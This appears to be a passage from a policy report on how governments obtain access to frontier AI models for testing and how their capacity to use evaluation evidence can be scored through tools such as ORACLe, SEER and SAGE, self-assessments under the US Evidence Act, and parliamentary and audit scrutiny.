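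The order also leaves some doubt about who controls the release of results. It has the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence gives the NSA Director "such a determination". In a June letter to the White House, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) took this to mean that the Director decides when to share. Budd, a Republican, wanted the administration to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. But "such a determination" could equally refer to the decision about which models count as covered, which is how the Federation of American Scientists reads it. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the new process remained confidential.

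### The UK depends on consent

UK AISI has no statutory right to see a model or a document, so it gets only what developers agree to provide, which has sometimes been a lot. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters and told them how the filters work and where they had already failed. With that information, testers can target a safeguard's weak points, which would take much longer to find from outside.

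Time has been a bigger problem. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, about a quarter of the European Code's 20 business days. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong, so they tend to find only obvious weaknesses.

Voluntary access can produce better cooperation than legal compulsion, because a company's engineers may explain things that a lawyer answering a formal demand would leave out. But it works least well when a government most needs access, because a company with an embarrassing model can legally delay testing until just before the release or offer only the public version. UK AISI also has a reason to avoid disputes with a company, since it will want to test the company's next model. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether this led it to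 soften its findings.

### Five differences

| | EU: AI Act | US: developer agreements | US: Executive Order 14409 | UK: voluntary access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compulsion** | Fines for refusal | None | None | None |
| **Timing** | When the legal grounds exist, with no routine test before release | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Often before release, sometimes for under a week |
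| **Depth** | Up to weights, source code and whatever employees can reach | May include versions without safeguards | Not specified | Has included details of safety filters |
| **Secrecy** | Public rules, with protection for business secrets | No public transparency about testing in the 2024 versions | Classified benchmarks | Depends on terms agreed with each company |
| **Right to publish** | The Commission can overrule a claim of confidentiality | No published guarantee | Agencies share results with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | UK AISI publishes some findings but has no statutory right to disclose company information |

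The right to publish is harder to judge than the other four points. Brundage and colleagues report that companies usually set the terms of outside assessors' confidential access in individual contracts, that the public rarely sees those terms, and that companies can influence what the assessors publish. When an institute reports no weakness, readers therefore often can't tell whether it found none or had agreed not to mention one.

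The European rules are clearer. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can ask a company to justify each claim of secrecy. If the Commission finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it gives the company a week to object and can then overrule the objection. But this power covers only particular information, and the Commission's regulation does not require anyone to publish the results of an evaluation.

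### What an office needs before it can use a power

An office needs secure computers if it keeps a model's weights itself. The European regulation doesn't require the company to hand over a copy if evaluators can work on the company's servers, but then the company can watch the tests. Sensitive details of models and cyber threats also need protection, and the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering them in federal systems could attract attackers. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets, so agencies must pay for any extra protection from money they already have.

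Officials also need people who are allowed to see the material. The American benchmarks are classified, so an expert without a security clearance can't help check them. In the EU, the Commission must assess whether an outside expert has proper information security before appointing them. It also considers any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous twelve months. It can keep a list of suitable experts and appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, which should save weeks. It needs to do these checks in advance, though, so that the list already has experts on it when an incident happens.

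Evaluators need to have their tests ready, and they need enough capacity to run them. Suppose an evaluation has 200 tasks, each attempt takes an hour, and the evaluators want ten attempts at each task, for a total of 2,000 hours. If the company allows five sessions at once, the tests take almost 17 days of continuous running. If it allows 50, they take 40 hours. A developer that grants a generous four weeks of access can therefore still prevent a thorough evaluation by limiting the speed, perhaps without intending to. Under the European regulation, the Commission can specify minimum speed and capacity in its decision. In voluntary schemes, companies have to be persuaded to provide enough of both.

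More time for testing isn't always better, because developers often change a model in the last weeks before release, and an evaluator who starts early may test something quite different from the finished product. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every finding come with the conditions under which it remains valid, and that it lapse when those conditions change. An office that advises ministers would therefore need to keep a few days free to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

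Access to the probabilities behind a model's answers can partly make up for a short test, because evaluators need fewer attempts. But the AI Office's unit of about 36 people could easily request more documents than it has time to read.

### Why developers limit access

Security is the developers' strongest reason for limiting access. A model without safeguards could help a dishonest evaluator attack a computer network, and a list of ways around a safety filter could help criminals if it leaked. Even grey-box access can reveal more than the developer intended, as researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words.

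Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already manage similar risks with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. Evaluators can also use many grey-box and white-box methods through a programming interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This reply seems convincing for grey-box access, which they consider feasible now, but less so for white-box access, because a company can recover from a leaked financial report but can't get stolen weights back. The technology for protecting such tests is also limited. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls testing on the developer's premises the preferred format but "currently unfeasible".

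Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails as a safeguard, to record what each evaluator did. If the developer keeps these records, it learns the test questions and could train its next model on them. The European regulation therefore lets the Commission require a developer to switch off logging that tracks the Commission's access, as far as the evaluation requires. But with the logs off, the developer might not notice that someone had stolen an evaluator's account. The Commission could keep the records itself, but would then have to protect them.

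Trade secrets are a separate concern, because evaluators often work for several companies. An evaluator who has seen how one developer filters its training data may unintentionally use that knowledge at a competitor, even if a confidentiality agreement stops them from passing on documents. Assigning separate teams to competing companies would help, but few organisations have enough specialists. Developers also say that working with evaluators takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to deal with evaluators and follow a common standard, so that they don't have to negotiate new terms for every model.

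Liability gives companies a reason to withhold documents in particular. In the EU, a company can't rely on confidentiality to keep a damaging memo out of a case against it, because the Commission may disclose and use information it needs to prove an infringement. The company's lawyers may therefore prefer to give narrow answers or advise staff to write less down. Fines for incomplete answers discourage overly narrow ones but do little to stop staff from writing less down. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors and researchers who act in good faith. That would make evaluators more willing to look for problems, but the developer would still be liable for what they found.

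## Interviews and surveys that score an organisation's capacity

Two offices with the same number of staff and the same access to a model can still differ in how well they handle the evidence they receive, for example because only one trains its officials to read test results and stores old findings where colleagues can find them. Health researchers have tried to score such differences. Researchers from the Sax Institute and elsewhere developed the three most detailed instruments for the SPIRIT trial. ORACLe scores an organisation's tools and systems for using research. SEER is a survey in which officials rate their own capacity, and SAGE scores how officials used research when they wrote a particular policy document.

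### How ORACLe works

In *The development of ORACLe* (2016), Makkar, Turner and colleagues searched articles for examples of what helps or hinders organisations in using research. They sorted the examples into eight domains, discussed these with nine senior Australian health policymakers, and kept seven. They dropped the eighth, which covered systems for analysing how the organisation itself uses research, such as internal audits, because only two of the policymakers could give a concrete example. Dropping it is understandable but unfortunate, since an office that never reviews how it used earlier evidence may not find out that it misread some.

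After pilot interviews in a few agencies, the researchers settled on 23 questions, which an interviewer normally puts to one senior leader. They chose leaders because ordinary staff may not know about all the tools their agency has. Someone who took no part in the interview then scores each answer from the transcript and recording. A tool or system gets 3 points if it is present to a large extent, 2 if present to a limited extent, and 1 if absent.

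The marking guide puts a lot of weight on written rules. An agency gets 3 points for requiring or encouraging research in policymaking only if its documents do so explicitly and explain how to use research. If everyone assumes that staff will consult research but no document mentions it, the agency gets 1 point. Some scores also depend on how often staff do something. For example, an agency gets 3 points for circulating research internally only if staff do it several times a month.

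Scoring rules that give credit for written manuals make it easier for two scorers to agree. But under these rules, an office whose staff ignore its excellent manual can outscore one that has no manual but whose staff read every test report carefully.

The scorer averages the answers within each domain, so an agency that trains its staff every year (3 points) but ignores training in their performance reviews (1 point) gets 2 for staff training. The scorer then has to combine the seven domain scores, each between 1 and 3, into a total.

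### Where the weights come from

The researchers didn't want to weight all seven domains equally, so they ran a *discrete choice experiment*, in which people choose between imagined alternatives. They recruited 24 experts, first by contacting people whose articles they had reviewed and then by asking those experts for more names. Each expert saw 16 pairs of imagined organisations and picked the one in each pair that made more effective use of research. For example, one organisation might have extensive staff training but no system for evaluating its policies, while the other had the reverse. Having to choose forces experts to make trade-offs. If they rated each domain separately, they could call all seven very important.

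The researchers then fitted a conditional logit model to the choices. It gives each organisation a value, and the larger the gap between two organisations' values, the more likely an expert is to choose the one with the higher value. The value is

V = 3.59 + the sum over all seven domains of (*bx* + *cx*²),

where *x* is the domain score minus 2. It equals −1 if a domain is absent, 0 if it is present to a limited extent and 1 if it is present to a large extent. The researchers estimated *b* and *c* separately for each domain and also calculated how much each domain influenced the experts' choices.

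| Domain | *b* | *c* | Relative importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Documented procedures for making policy** | 0.83 | −0.72 | 11.88% |
| **Support for leaders** | 0.97 | −0.25 | 19.48% |
| **Staff training** | 1.07 | −0.61 | 20.53% |
| **Tools for finding and applying research** | 0.96 | −0.71 | 17.57% |
| **Generating new research** | 0.61 | −0.67 | 8.74% |
| **Evaluating policies** | 0.75 | −0.64 | 10.96% |
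| **Links with researchers** | 0.75 | −0.51 | 10.84% |

Because *c* is negative, the first improvement in a domain counts for more than the second. Going from no staff training to some adds 1.07 + 0.61 = 1.68, while going from some to a lot adds 1.07 − 0.61 = 0.46. In a standard logit model, these gaps mean that about 84 per cent of experts would prefer an organisation with some training to an otherwise identical one with none, and about 61 per cent would prefer one with a lot of training to one with some.

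The same pattern affects the total. An agency with the lowest score in every domain has a total of −6.46, one with 2 in every domain has 3.59, and one with 3 in every domain has 5.42. Going from nothing to a limited amount of everything therefore covers about 85 per cent of the range from worst to best, so a mediocre agency can score close to the maximum.

For generating new research, the step from "limited" to "large" lowers the value by 0.06. This drop is far smaller than the statistical uncertainty, so it doesn't mean that experts disapprove of research, but an agency gets no extra credit for doing a lot of it. Makkar and colleagues think the experts gave this domain little importance because policy agencies mostly use other people's research. That reasoning doesn't apply to UK AISI, whose main job is to test models.

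Twenty-four experts is also a small sample. Choice studies in health had 259 participants on average, according to a review the developers cite. The developers reply that their experts were experienced and didn't differ significantly in their preferences.

The weights measure what the experts believe, and surveying more experts like them wouldn't fix this more basic problem. Nobody checked whether agencies that train their staff use research better than agencies that commission studies. Many of the experts had also written the articles from which the researchers drew the seven domains, so it isn't surprising that they considered all seven important.

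### SEER asks the officials themselves

SEER is an online survey of individual policymakers, who may know about problems their leaders miss, such as a database that the office subscribes to but nobody can use. Four of its scales measure capacity: how much officials value research, how confident they are in using it, how much they think their organisation values it, and which tools and systems they think the organisation provides. Other questions cover what officials have recently done to find, judge or produce research and how they used it.

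The developers of the SEER survey took questions from existing surveys where they could and wrote the rest. They tried the survey on eight policymakers, revised it, tried it on 18 more, and later shortened it because long surveys discourage people from answering. *Development and validation of SEER (Seeking, Engaging with and Evaluating Research)* reports the main test, in which 150 of the 272 staff invited from 12 Australian agencies responded.

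SEER's four capacity scales did fairly well. Officials answered related questions consistently, with a coefficient above 0.7 on each scale, where 1 would be perfect consistency. Fifty-seven people accepted an invitation to repeat the survey three to four weeks later, too soon for their skills to have changed much. Agreement between the two rounds was above 0.7 for three scales and 0.59 for the fourth. Scores also correlated moderately, above 0.4, with an existing survey on similar subjects. The evidence for the questions about what officials do with research was "equivocal", so SEER is better at measuring how capable officials feel than whether they use research.

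Surveys that ask officials how capable they feel can give misleading scores. An official who is sure that a model is harmless because it failed a dangerous task twenty times would give consistent answers about their own confidence, both on the day and a month later, and would score highly. Someone who had learned how often such failures come from poor testing might feel less confident and score lower.

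SEER scores also depend on who replies. *Increasing the capacity of policy agencies to use research findings* reports that 56 per cent of eligible staff in the SPIRIT trial responded overall, with the rate falling from 63 per cent in the first round to 38 per cent in the second. If officials with little interest in research are less likely to answer a survey about it, the average score will be too high. The average may also change between rounds because different people answered.

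### SAGE follows one document

SAGE comes closest to measuring actual use. The interviewer asks about a policy document that the agency approved in the past six months, and speaks to the person who knows most about its development. *How was research engaged with and used* applied SAGE to 131 policy documents, and a liaison at each agency nominated the interviewees.

SAGE has ten domains, of which six cover what the official did to obtain and judge research, and the other four cover the four kinds of research use in the SPIRIT framework. The scorer uses a Sax Institute checklist to tick each action the official described, such as searching an academic database, and then adds up the points. Each domain has a maximum of 9 points, and over 50 experts helped decide how many points each action should earn.

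SAGE avoids some problems of earlier measures because it concerns a particular document. An official can more easily exaggerate how often they use research than describe a literature search that never took place. *Preliminary testing of the reliability and feasibility of SAGE* found only six earlier measures of research use in health policymaking. Several covered only direct use or concerned research in general instead of a specific policy, and some had no systematic way to score the answers.

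But the interviewer still relies on the official's memory and honesty. The result also depends on which documents the agency selects. In the study that compared ORACLe with SAGE at six Sydney agencies, each agency picked the four documents it thought best represented its use of research. The scores therefore describe the agencies' best work, which may be quite different from what they do in a hurry.

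SAGE's definition of research may also be too narrow for frontier AI. According to *Using conjoint analysis to develop a system of scoring policymakers’ use*, it covers published articles and books, as well as less formal material such as internal studies and reports on authoritative websites. The institute's own test results would qualify, and a developer's safety report probably would too. Raw incident logs might not, although an official could learn more from them than from any article.

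### How well ORACLe holds up

In 2016, ORACLe's developers wrote that it had yet to be validated. Independent scorers agreed closely with one another, which shows that the marking guide was usable but not that the score measures capacity. The usual statistical test of whether the questions form seven domains needs many respondents, and it is hard to recruit enough executives. The developers therefore consider ORACLe better suited to finding weaknesses that an agency can fix than to grading agencies.

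Their concern that one executive may not know about every tool applies to any large organisation. They suggest instead interviewing four to six senior staff from each agency, as Anita Kothari and colleagues did in earlier Canadian research. Kothari's team tested *Is Research Working for You?*, a four-step self-assessment for health organisations that covers acquiring, assessing, adapting and applying research.

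The "adapt" step would be useful for AI because it covers relating a general finding to the organisation's own situation, such as using a benchmark score to work out the danger to a hospital with old software. ORACLe has questions about guidance on finding, appraising and applying research, but none about who does this step or how well. A group discussion might also reveal disagreements that an interview with one leader would not show, though junior members might hesitate to contradict their director.

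The comparison in Sydney is the main check on whether a high ORACLe score goes with greater use of research. The two matched in four of six agencies. The agency with the lowest ORACLe score had no written procedures for making policy and no staff training, but it carried out several research projects of its own, and several of its staff also held university posts. It may therefore not have needed written procedures, which suggests why the score and the use of research sometimes differ. Written procedures may still help in some cases, since the agency that made extensive use of research in three of the four ways was the only one that had an explicit instruction in its procedures to consult research.

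Neither case can settle the question. The comparison is also weakened because, in Makkar and colleagues' account of the six agencies, the researcher who scored the SAGE interviews also helped score the ORACLe interviews. Knowing that an agency had good systems could have influenced how generously he read its answers about use, or the reverse.

In *Exploring evidence use and capacity for health services management and planning*, Baumann and Wyss (2024) translated ORACLe into German and used it to interview the top administrators of six Swiss cantonal health administrations by telephone. The administrations' total scores averaged 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and all six were between 4.4 and 5.8. Most scored highest on producing or commissioning research and on links with researchers. They scored lowest on support for leaders, staff training and research tools, the three most heavily weighted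 domains.

The Swiss scale shows why totals from different studies can't be compared directly. ORACLe's developers describe a total from 0 to 10, Baumann and Wyss use 0 to 9, and the Sydney comparison gives a total out of 3. The formula produces values from −6.46 to 5.42, so researchers have to convert them before reporting a score. A 5 in one study and a 2 in another could therefore describe equally capable agencies.

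Baumann and Wyss had trouble fitting some answers into the three categories, so a second person scored all the interviews and the two scorers discussed their disagreements. They recommend more precise questions and categories. Only six of the 16 administrations they approached took part. Those that declined cited their workload during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the study may have missed the most overstretched administrations.

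The study also included longer interviews with 12 civil servants. Links with researchers had scored well, but the interviews showed that they were sporadic. The civil servants mainly wanted more time, more colleagues and better data. One regretted that "you just can't spend money if you don't have time" to manage an outside study. ORACLe has no question about workload, budget or the number of staff, which might help explain why large and small cantons got similar totals. An AI office could likewise have a training programme, a library and a good archive, but only two people to read a 200-page safety report.

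### Scoring UK AISI from public information

All these results come from work with health bodies. Applying ORACLe to UK AISI shows how much of the assessment someone could complete without an interview. The exercise illustrates the method and does not rate the institute.

The public information described earlier answers three of the 23 questions reasonably well. The institute has over 100 technical staff, so it gets 3 points for expertise that belongs to particular roles. It gets another 3 for internal research, because it disclosed findings from its own cyber tests in summer 2026. It should get at least 2 points for informal collaboration with researchers, because it houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, which outside researchers write.

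The other 20 answers are unknown. The table shows each domain's lowest score if every unknown answer gets 1 point, and its highest score if every unknown answer and informal collaboration get 3. The contributions come from ORACLe's formula. The four-part question about journals, databases, libraries and reference software counts as one question here.

| Domain | What outsiders can score | Possible domain score | Contribution, lowest to highest score |
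|---|---|---|---|
| **Documented procedures** | Nothing | 1–3 | −1.55 to 0.11 |
| **Support for leaders** | Nothing | 1–3 | −1.22 to 0.72 |
| **Staff training** | Nothing | 1–3 | −1.68 to 0.46 |
| **Research tools** | 1 of 6 questions | 1.33–3 | −0.96 to 0.25 |
| **New research** | 1 of 2 questions | 2–3 | 0.00 to −0.06 |
| **Evaluating policies** | Nothing | 1–3 | −1.39 to 0.11 |
| **Links with researchers** | 1 of 5 questions | 1.2–3 | −0.93 to 0.24 |

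The lowest scores add up to −7.73, for a total of 3.59 − 7.73 = −4.14. The highest scores add up to 1.83, for a total of 3.59 + 1.83 = 5.42. A linear conversion to a scale from 0 to 10 adds 6.46 to the total, divides by 11.88 and multiplies by 10. UK AISI could then score anything from 2.0 to 10, though the developers may use a different conversion.

That range is too wide to be useful. Outsiders can't score four of the seven domains at all, and two of these, support for leaders and staff training, carry the greatest weight. They can score new research best, but the remaining uncertainty in that domain hardly affects the total. Filling each gap with a neutral 2 gives a total of about 8.7, which looks excellent but consists almost entirely of guesses.

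Further research would narrow the range. Job advertisements may show whether senior posts require skill in using research, and conference programmes and published contracts would reveal some links with researchers. Internal newsletters and performance reviews would remain unavailable. A cooperative leader could answer every question quickly, since the Swiss ORACLe interviews took 48 minutes on average. But if ministers used the score to set budgets, the leader would have a reason to give flattering answers, or unflattering ones if a low score brought more money. An assessor would then also need to see the manuals and training records.

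Some of the questions also fit UK AISI badly because it doesn't make policy. An assessor could put the questions about policymaking procedures to its parent department, DSIT, but the answers would describe a different organisation. For a testing institute, it would make sense to score the testers and the officials who receive their reports separately, because an average could hide the problem if nobody in the department understood the reports.

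### What an AI version would need

ORACLe has no questions about computing power, speed, access to models, or evidence held by the companies a government oversees. Health agencies need these less because they can read most of the research they use in journals, and a new vaccine study usually stays relevant for more than a few months.

New questions could keep ORACLe's three-point format and, like many of the existing ones, ask about the past six months. This would show what an office had actually done with its rights and budget. Possible wordings would be:

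| Subject | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access to models** | Staff tested several models before release, including versions without safeguards | Staff tested some models before release, but only with safeguards or for less than a week | Staff had only the access that any customer has |
| **Computing power** | Staff could run all the tests they had planned, with enough attempts | Staff had to shorten or drop some tests | Staff couldn't run their most important tests |
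| **Speed** | Advice usually arrived before the decision | Advice sometimes arrived in time | Advice usually arrived too late |
| **Company evidence** | Staff obtained the logs and documents they needed and checked them | Staff obtained only some of them, or couldn't check them | Staff relied on what companies published |

Some of these scores would depend on people outside the office. If a company refuses to share its logs, the office loses points even though its staff did nothing wrong. A minister still needs to know that the logs are missing, but the assessor should record the reason for each low score so that a director who wants to improve the office can see which problems are within its control.

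The weights would also have to change. Researchers could repeat the choice experiment with people who test AI models and officials who use the results, but the original design can only estimate the separate effect of each domain, not whether one domain matters more when another is present. This limitation would matter more for AI, because computing power may be of little use to an AI office without access to a model.

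Because the existing formula simply adds up domain scores, high scores in some domains can hide a serious failure in another. Suppose a testing institute gets 3 in every domain except new research, where it gets 1 because it neither ran nor commissioned any tests. Its total is 4.20, or 9.0 out of 10 on the straight-line scale, even though it has failed at its main task.

One solution would be to set a minimum score for each capacity a task requires. An office that scored 1 on access would then count as unable to verify a company's claims about an unreleased model, regardless of its other scores, though it might still be able to advise on published incident reports. Separate verdicts for each task would be less convenient than a single number, but a minister could see from them which questions the office can answer.

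Researchers could adapt SEER to test officials instead of asking how confident they are. They could give officials a mock safety report with ten planted flaws, such as an unreported number of attempts or a test that counts refusals as failures, and see how many they find. For SAGE, an assessor could pick recent model releases at random and trace what officials did with the evidence on each, so that the office couldn't submit only its best work. Both would take more effort than a survey. The second would also require access to confidential files, so an auditor or another official with a security clearance would probably have to do it.

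## Official self-assessments and audits

Auditors and parliamentary committees can demand government papers that outside researchers rarely see. In the US, the largest federal agencies must assess their own capacity to produce and use evidence and publish the result.

### What the Evidence Act requires

The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, or Evidence Act, became law in January 2019. It requires agencies to assess their statistics, evaluation, research and analysis every four years under five headings. The Act doesn't define the headings, so the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, supplied a question for each. The questions appear in *Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The last column adapts them to a centre that tests AI models.

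| Heading | OMB's question, in brief | For a testing centre |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | What work is happening, and where? | Which models and dangers does nobody test? |
| **Quality** | Are the data useful, objective and sound? | Does anyone read the logs for copied answers? |
| **Methods** | Are the methods rigorous and suited to the task? | Did testers try hard enough to draw out the ability? |
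| **Effectiveness** | Does the work meet users' needs and reach them? | Did the results arrive before the decision? |
| **Independence** | Is the work free from bias and improper influence? | Could a developer or a minister hold back a result? |

These are good questions to ask about the American testing centre. Independence, for instance, isn't among the seven domains that ORACLe scores.

The Act adds six requirements. An agency must list the activities it is evaluating or analysing. It must judge how far its evaluations and analyses serve its divisions, balance purposes such as learning and accountability, and use suitable methods. It must also judge whether it has the people and procedures to plan evaluations and share findings, and whether it can help staff use research and data in their daily work.

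*Phase 1 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (Vought, 2019), OMB memorandum M-19-23, put each agency's Evaluation Officer in charge of its self-assessment. Agencies must choose this official without regard to political affiliation. They can use any format that shows their strengths and weaknesses and provides a baseline for measuring improvement. Only 24 agencies have to comply. The memorandum "strongly encouraged" their bureaus to do their own assessments, so NIST and the AI centre inside it can decline.

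The Act also uses "evaluation" differently from AI researchers, to mean an assessment of how effective and efficient a programme, policy or organisation is. A test of whether a model can break into a hospital network isn't an evaluation under the Act, though it would probably count as research or analysis. An Evaluation Officer could therefore report accurately on every evaluation at NIST without mentioning AI models.

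### How agencies assessed themselves

Agencies published their first assessments in 2022. GAO analysed 23 of them and interviewed officials. The Defense Department, the twenty-fourth agency, had not published one by May 2024. Its officials blamed a reorganisation and planned to publish in time for the next round, due in February 2026. This matters for frontier AI because the NSA, part of the Defense Department, now decides which models count as covered under Executive Order 14409.

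Nine agencies used maturity models, which rate an organisation's ability from low to high. Nine used surveys, and seven of these ran into problems. Surveys with fixed answers could show that something was wrong but not why. Five used structured interviews, which gave better explanations but took longer and reached fewer people.

The results were hard to compare. Officials at 13 agencies had trouble interpreting OMB's guidance. At 12 agencies, staff had no common understanding of the terms, and some confused evaluations with audits or research studies. Six agencies described how they served different needs but did not assess whether they had balanced those needs well.

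Some agencies reported their weaknesses openly. The State Department said that its leaders and staff did not always have the skills to use evidence in policy, and it later hired eight data scientists. The Office of Personnel Management reported that its own managers had a low opinion of the technical rigour of its evidence work. But three agencies mostly offered recommendations without fully identifying the weaknesses behind them. Officials at two of these agencies told GAO that they had also written a more detailed internal version. They left the weaknesses out of the public version, sometimes because leaders or staff worried about how the weaknesses would look.

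A testing centre that the White House and several AI companies are watching probably has a stronger incentive to do this. It also has a better excuse, since admitting that nobody in government can test for a certain biological danger might alert people who want to exploit the gap.

GAO did not check whether the agencies' claims were true, so even this outside review relies on the agencies' own reports. GAO recommended that OMB find out what further guidance agencies need and collect lessons about methods. OMB neither agreed nor disagreed.

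### What the Commerce Department reported about NIST

The US Department of Commerce's *Evidence/Evaluation Capacity Assessment* (2022) does not mention AI. The department did the work in June 2021, more than two years before NIST had an AI testing centre. Each bureau listed its current and planned projects and rated them for quality, rigour, effectiveness and independence. The ratings reflected "the anticipated approach", so the effectiveness ratings for projects that had not started were predictions. The nine-page public version omits the ratings.

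The department counts NIST among the bureaus in the "evidence business". It says NIST publishes in peer-reviewed journals and has well-established procedures for planning research and putting it into practice. The evaluations planned for NIST concerned the commercialisation of new technologies, a programme that supports manufacturers, and a review by the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

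This reflects well on NIST as a whole, but it doesn't show whether 20 to 30 people can test AI agents. Peer review, for example, is a good check on a new way of measuring materials, but it usually takes much longer than the three weeks an adviser may have before a model's release.

The department requires its bureaus to report the findings of their programme evaluations to the Deputy Secretary and explain how they will use them. This rule would be worth copying for model tests, because it would give researchers a dated record of what officials intended to do about each finding.

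The round due in February 2026 was the first that could have covered the AI centre, though the law doesn't require the department to single out one small office. In March 2026, NIST briefed its visiting committee of outside advisers on the centre's focus areas, including the adoption of American AI, competition with China and secure deployment (NIST, 2026), but a list of aims gives the advisers little basis for judging the quality of the centre's tests.

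### British MPs come closest

No published audit appears to have examined how a frontier AI body uses technical evidence. The nearest is an inquiry by the UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). It ran from October 2022 to May 2024, and the government founded the AI Safety Institute during that time. The inquiry covered AI governance in general, but the committee's remit includes the evidence behind government decisions and the spending, administration and policy of DSIT, the institute's parent department.

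In November 2023, a week after the Bletchley Park summit, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, and Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official. In December it heard from the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, and the department's top official, Sarah Munby. The two transcripts contain 170 numbered questions. All four witnesses spoke for the government that had just set up the institute.

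The MPs praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team and urged the next government to let it keep recruiting, according to Research Professional News. Their "major concern" was that the institute couldn't access developers' future models. National Technology News' *MPs say government must 'fundamentally change' the way it thinks about AI* reports that they also wanted the government to identify any developer that refused access, because refusing would break the agreement made at the summit.

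The government replied in January 2025, after a general election. It agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult soon on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). UK AISI still has no statutory right to see a model, so the weakness the MPs identified remains. Their findings about the team and its access describe UK AISI's capacity but don't establish whether any minister used a test result.

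A House of Lords committee came closer to the question of judgement in February 2024, when it warned, as SCL reported, of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, where officials come to see things as the industry does. The committee asked for stronger governance in DSIT and the regulators to guard against capture and groupthink, according to International Business Times UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. The worry is sensible for an institute that hires from AI companies and needs their consent to test anything. The peers also thought the safety debate focused too much on catastrophic risks, a criticism that looks weaker after the loss-of-control incidents of 2026.

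Members of Parliament can also put written questions to ministers. In February 2026, one asked what assessment DSIT had made of whether its risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate. The answer by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, opened by describing the institute's purpose and its work with the national security community, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In April, he answered the next question listed there on the subject by saying that the institute had tested over 30 models. That figure is useful, but it doesn't distinguish between a model that testers had for four days and one they had for four weeks.

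### What the audit offices have examined instead

The UK's National Audit Office checks government spending for Parliament. Its head certifies DSIT's accounts, which include UK AISI's spending, but this gives only limited assurance about the institute's money. If a department spent £10 billion a year and its auditor tolerated total errors of up to 1 per cent, the margin would be £100 million, which is more than UK AISI's regular budget of £60 million. Auditors do look at smaller sums, but a clean opinion on the accounts isn't evidence that the institute spends its money well or that its tests are sound.

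The National Audit Office also studies whether programmes give value for money. Recent examples on its *Science and innovation* page cover research infrastructure, research grants and innovation in transport, and none has the AI Security Institute in its title. *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026) concentrates on how public services adopt and use AI, rather than on whether officials understand the dangers of frontier models.

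One advantage of an audit over a parliamentary question is that somebody follows it up. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that works with the audit office, had made recommendations about the government's own use of AI. In May 2026 Emran Mian, by then DSIT's top official, had to write to tell the committee that five of them would be late. He cited limited resources and a reorganisation, and gave new dates, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). If an auditor had recommended that DSIT record what it does with each UK AISI finding, the department would have to account for its progress in the same way.

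GAO has likewise concentrated on the government as a user and buyer of AI. It has reviewed how major federal agencies implement AI, and its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers how they buy it. GAO can't force anyone to accept its advice. For example, the White House science office rejected a recommendation that it tell agencies whether they counted as regulators with duties under federal AI guidance, according to FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI*.

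The most direct outside criticism of how evidence reaches American policymakers comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which writes that briefings on AI are infrequent because the government has too few experts. It also says that important questions go unanswered, such as whether AI systems already on classified government networks have exploitable weaknesses. The think tank wants a much larger centre, so it has a reason to emphasise these problems. The Government Accountability Office could check the criticism by counting the briefings and asking attendees what they learned.

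In a special report on the EU's AI policy published in May 2024, the European Court of Auditors examined whether the Commission had helped to build a European AI industry. The auditors found poor coordination and weak monitoring of EU-funded projects, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors criticises Commission's AI policy*. They concluded that the EU had failed to speed up investment enough to catch up with the world's leading companies, according to heise online's *EU Court of Auditors*. The AI Office was four months old at the time and had no enforcement powers, so auditors had little to examine. Since August 2026 there has been much more to examine, including the first requests for information.

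### What each kind of reviewer would notice

Suppose a testing centre tests a new model on a dangerous task 20 times, the model fails every time, and the centre tells the minister that the model is harmless. The testers know that they ran out of computing time and never gave the model the tools it needed. They could explain this in a self-assessment, but their director might cut the explanation from the public version. A financial auditor would find that the centre had paid for its computing properly. An MP could ask the director about the missing tools only if somebody had told the MP about them.

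An auditor who studied the test itself would have the best chance. The centre's papers should show how long the test ran and which tools the model had, but someone on the audit team would have to know why these details matter. Cohen and Levinthal's point about prior knowledge therefore applies to auditors too. An audit office without AI testers would probably check whether the centre had followed its written procedure, and would pass it if it had made the 20 attempts the procedure called for.

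Audit offices could hire testers for a single study. If an auditor picked ten past tests at random and had two independent testers spend two weeks on each, the work would take 200 working days, a little less than one full-time post for a year. At the Institute for Progress' figure of about $350,000 per federal post, this would cost roughly $320,000, or about 3 per cent of the American centre's regular budget, plus computing.

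An auditor who checked ten of the centre's tests at random would probably find a common problem but could easily miss a rare one. If a quarter of the centre's tests were badly flawed, the sample would include at least one flawed test about 94 per cent of the time. If only one test in 20 were flawed, the auditor would miss the problem about 60 per cent of the time. The auditor could improve the odds by choosing the tests that had mattered most to ministers, which would also show how officials had used the results.

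Few testers are independent of both the centre and the developers, and those who are would need to see confidential material that companies gave the centre under agreements the audit office didn't sign. Developers withdraw old models, so the auditor would have to start soon after a release, while the testers could still rerun the test on the same version.
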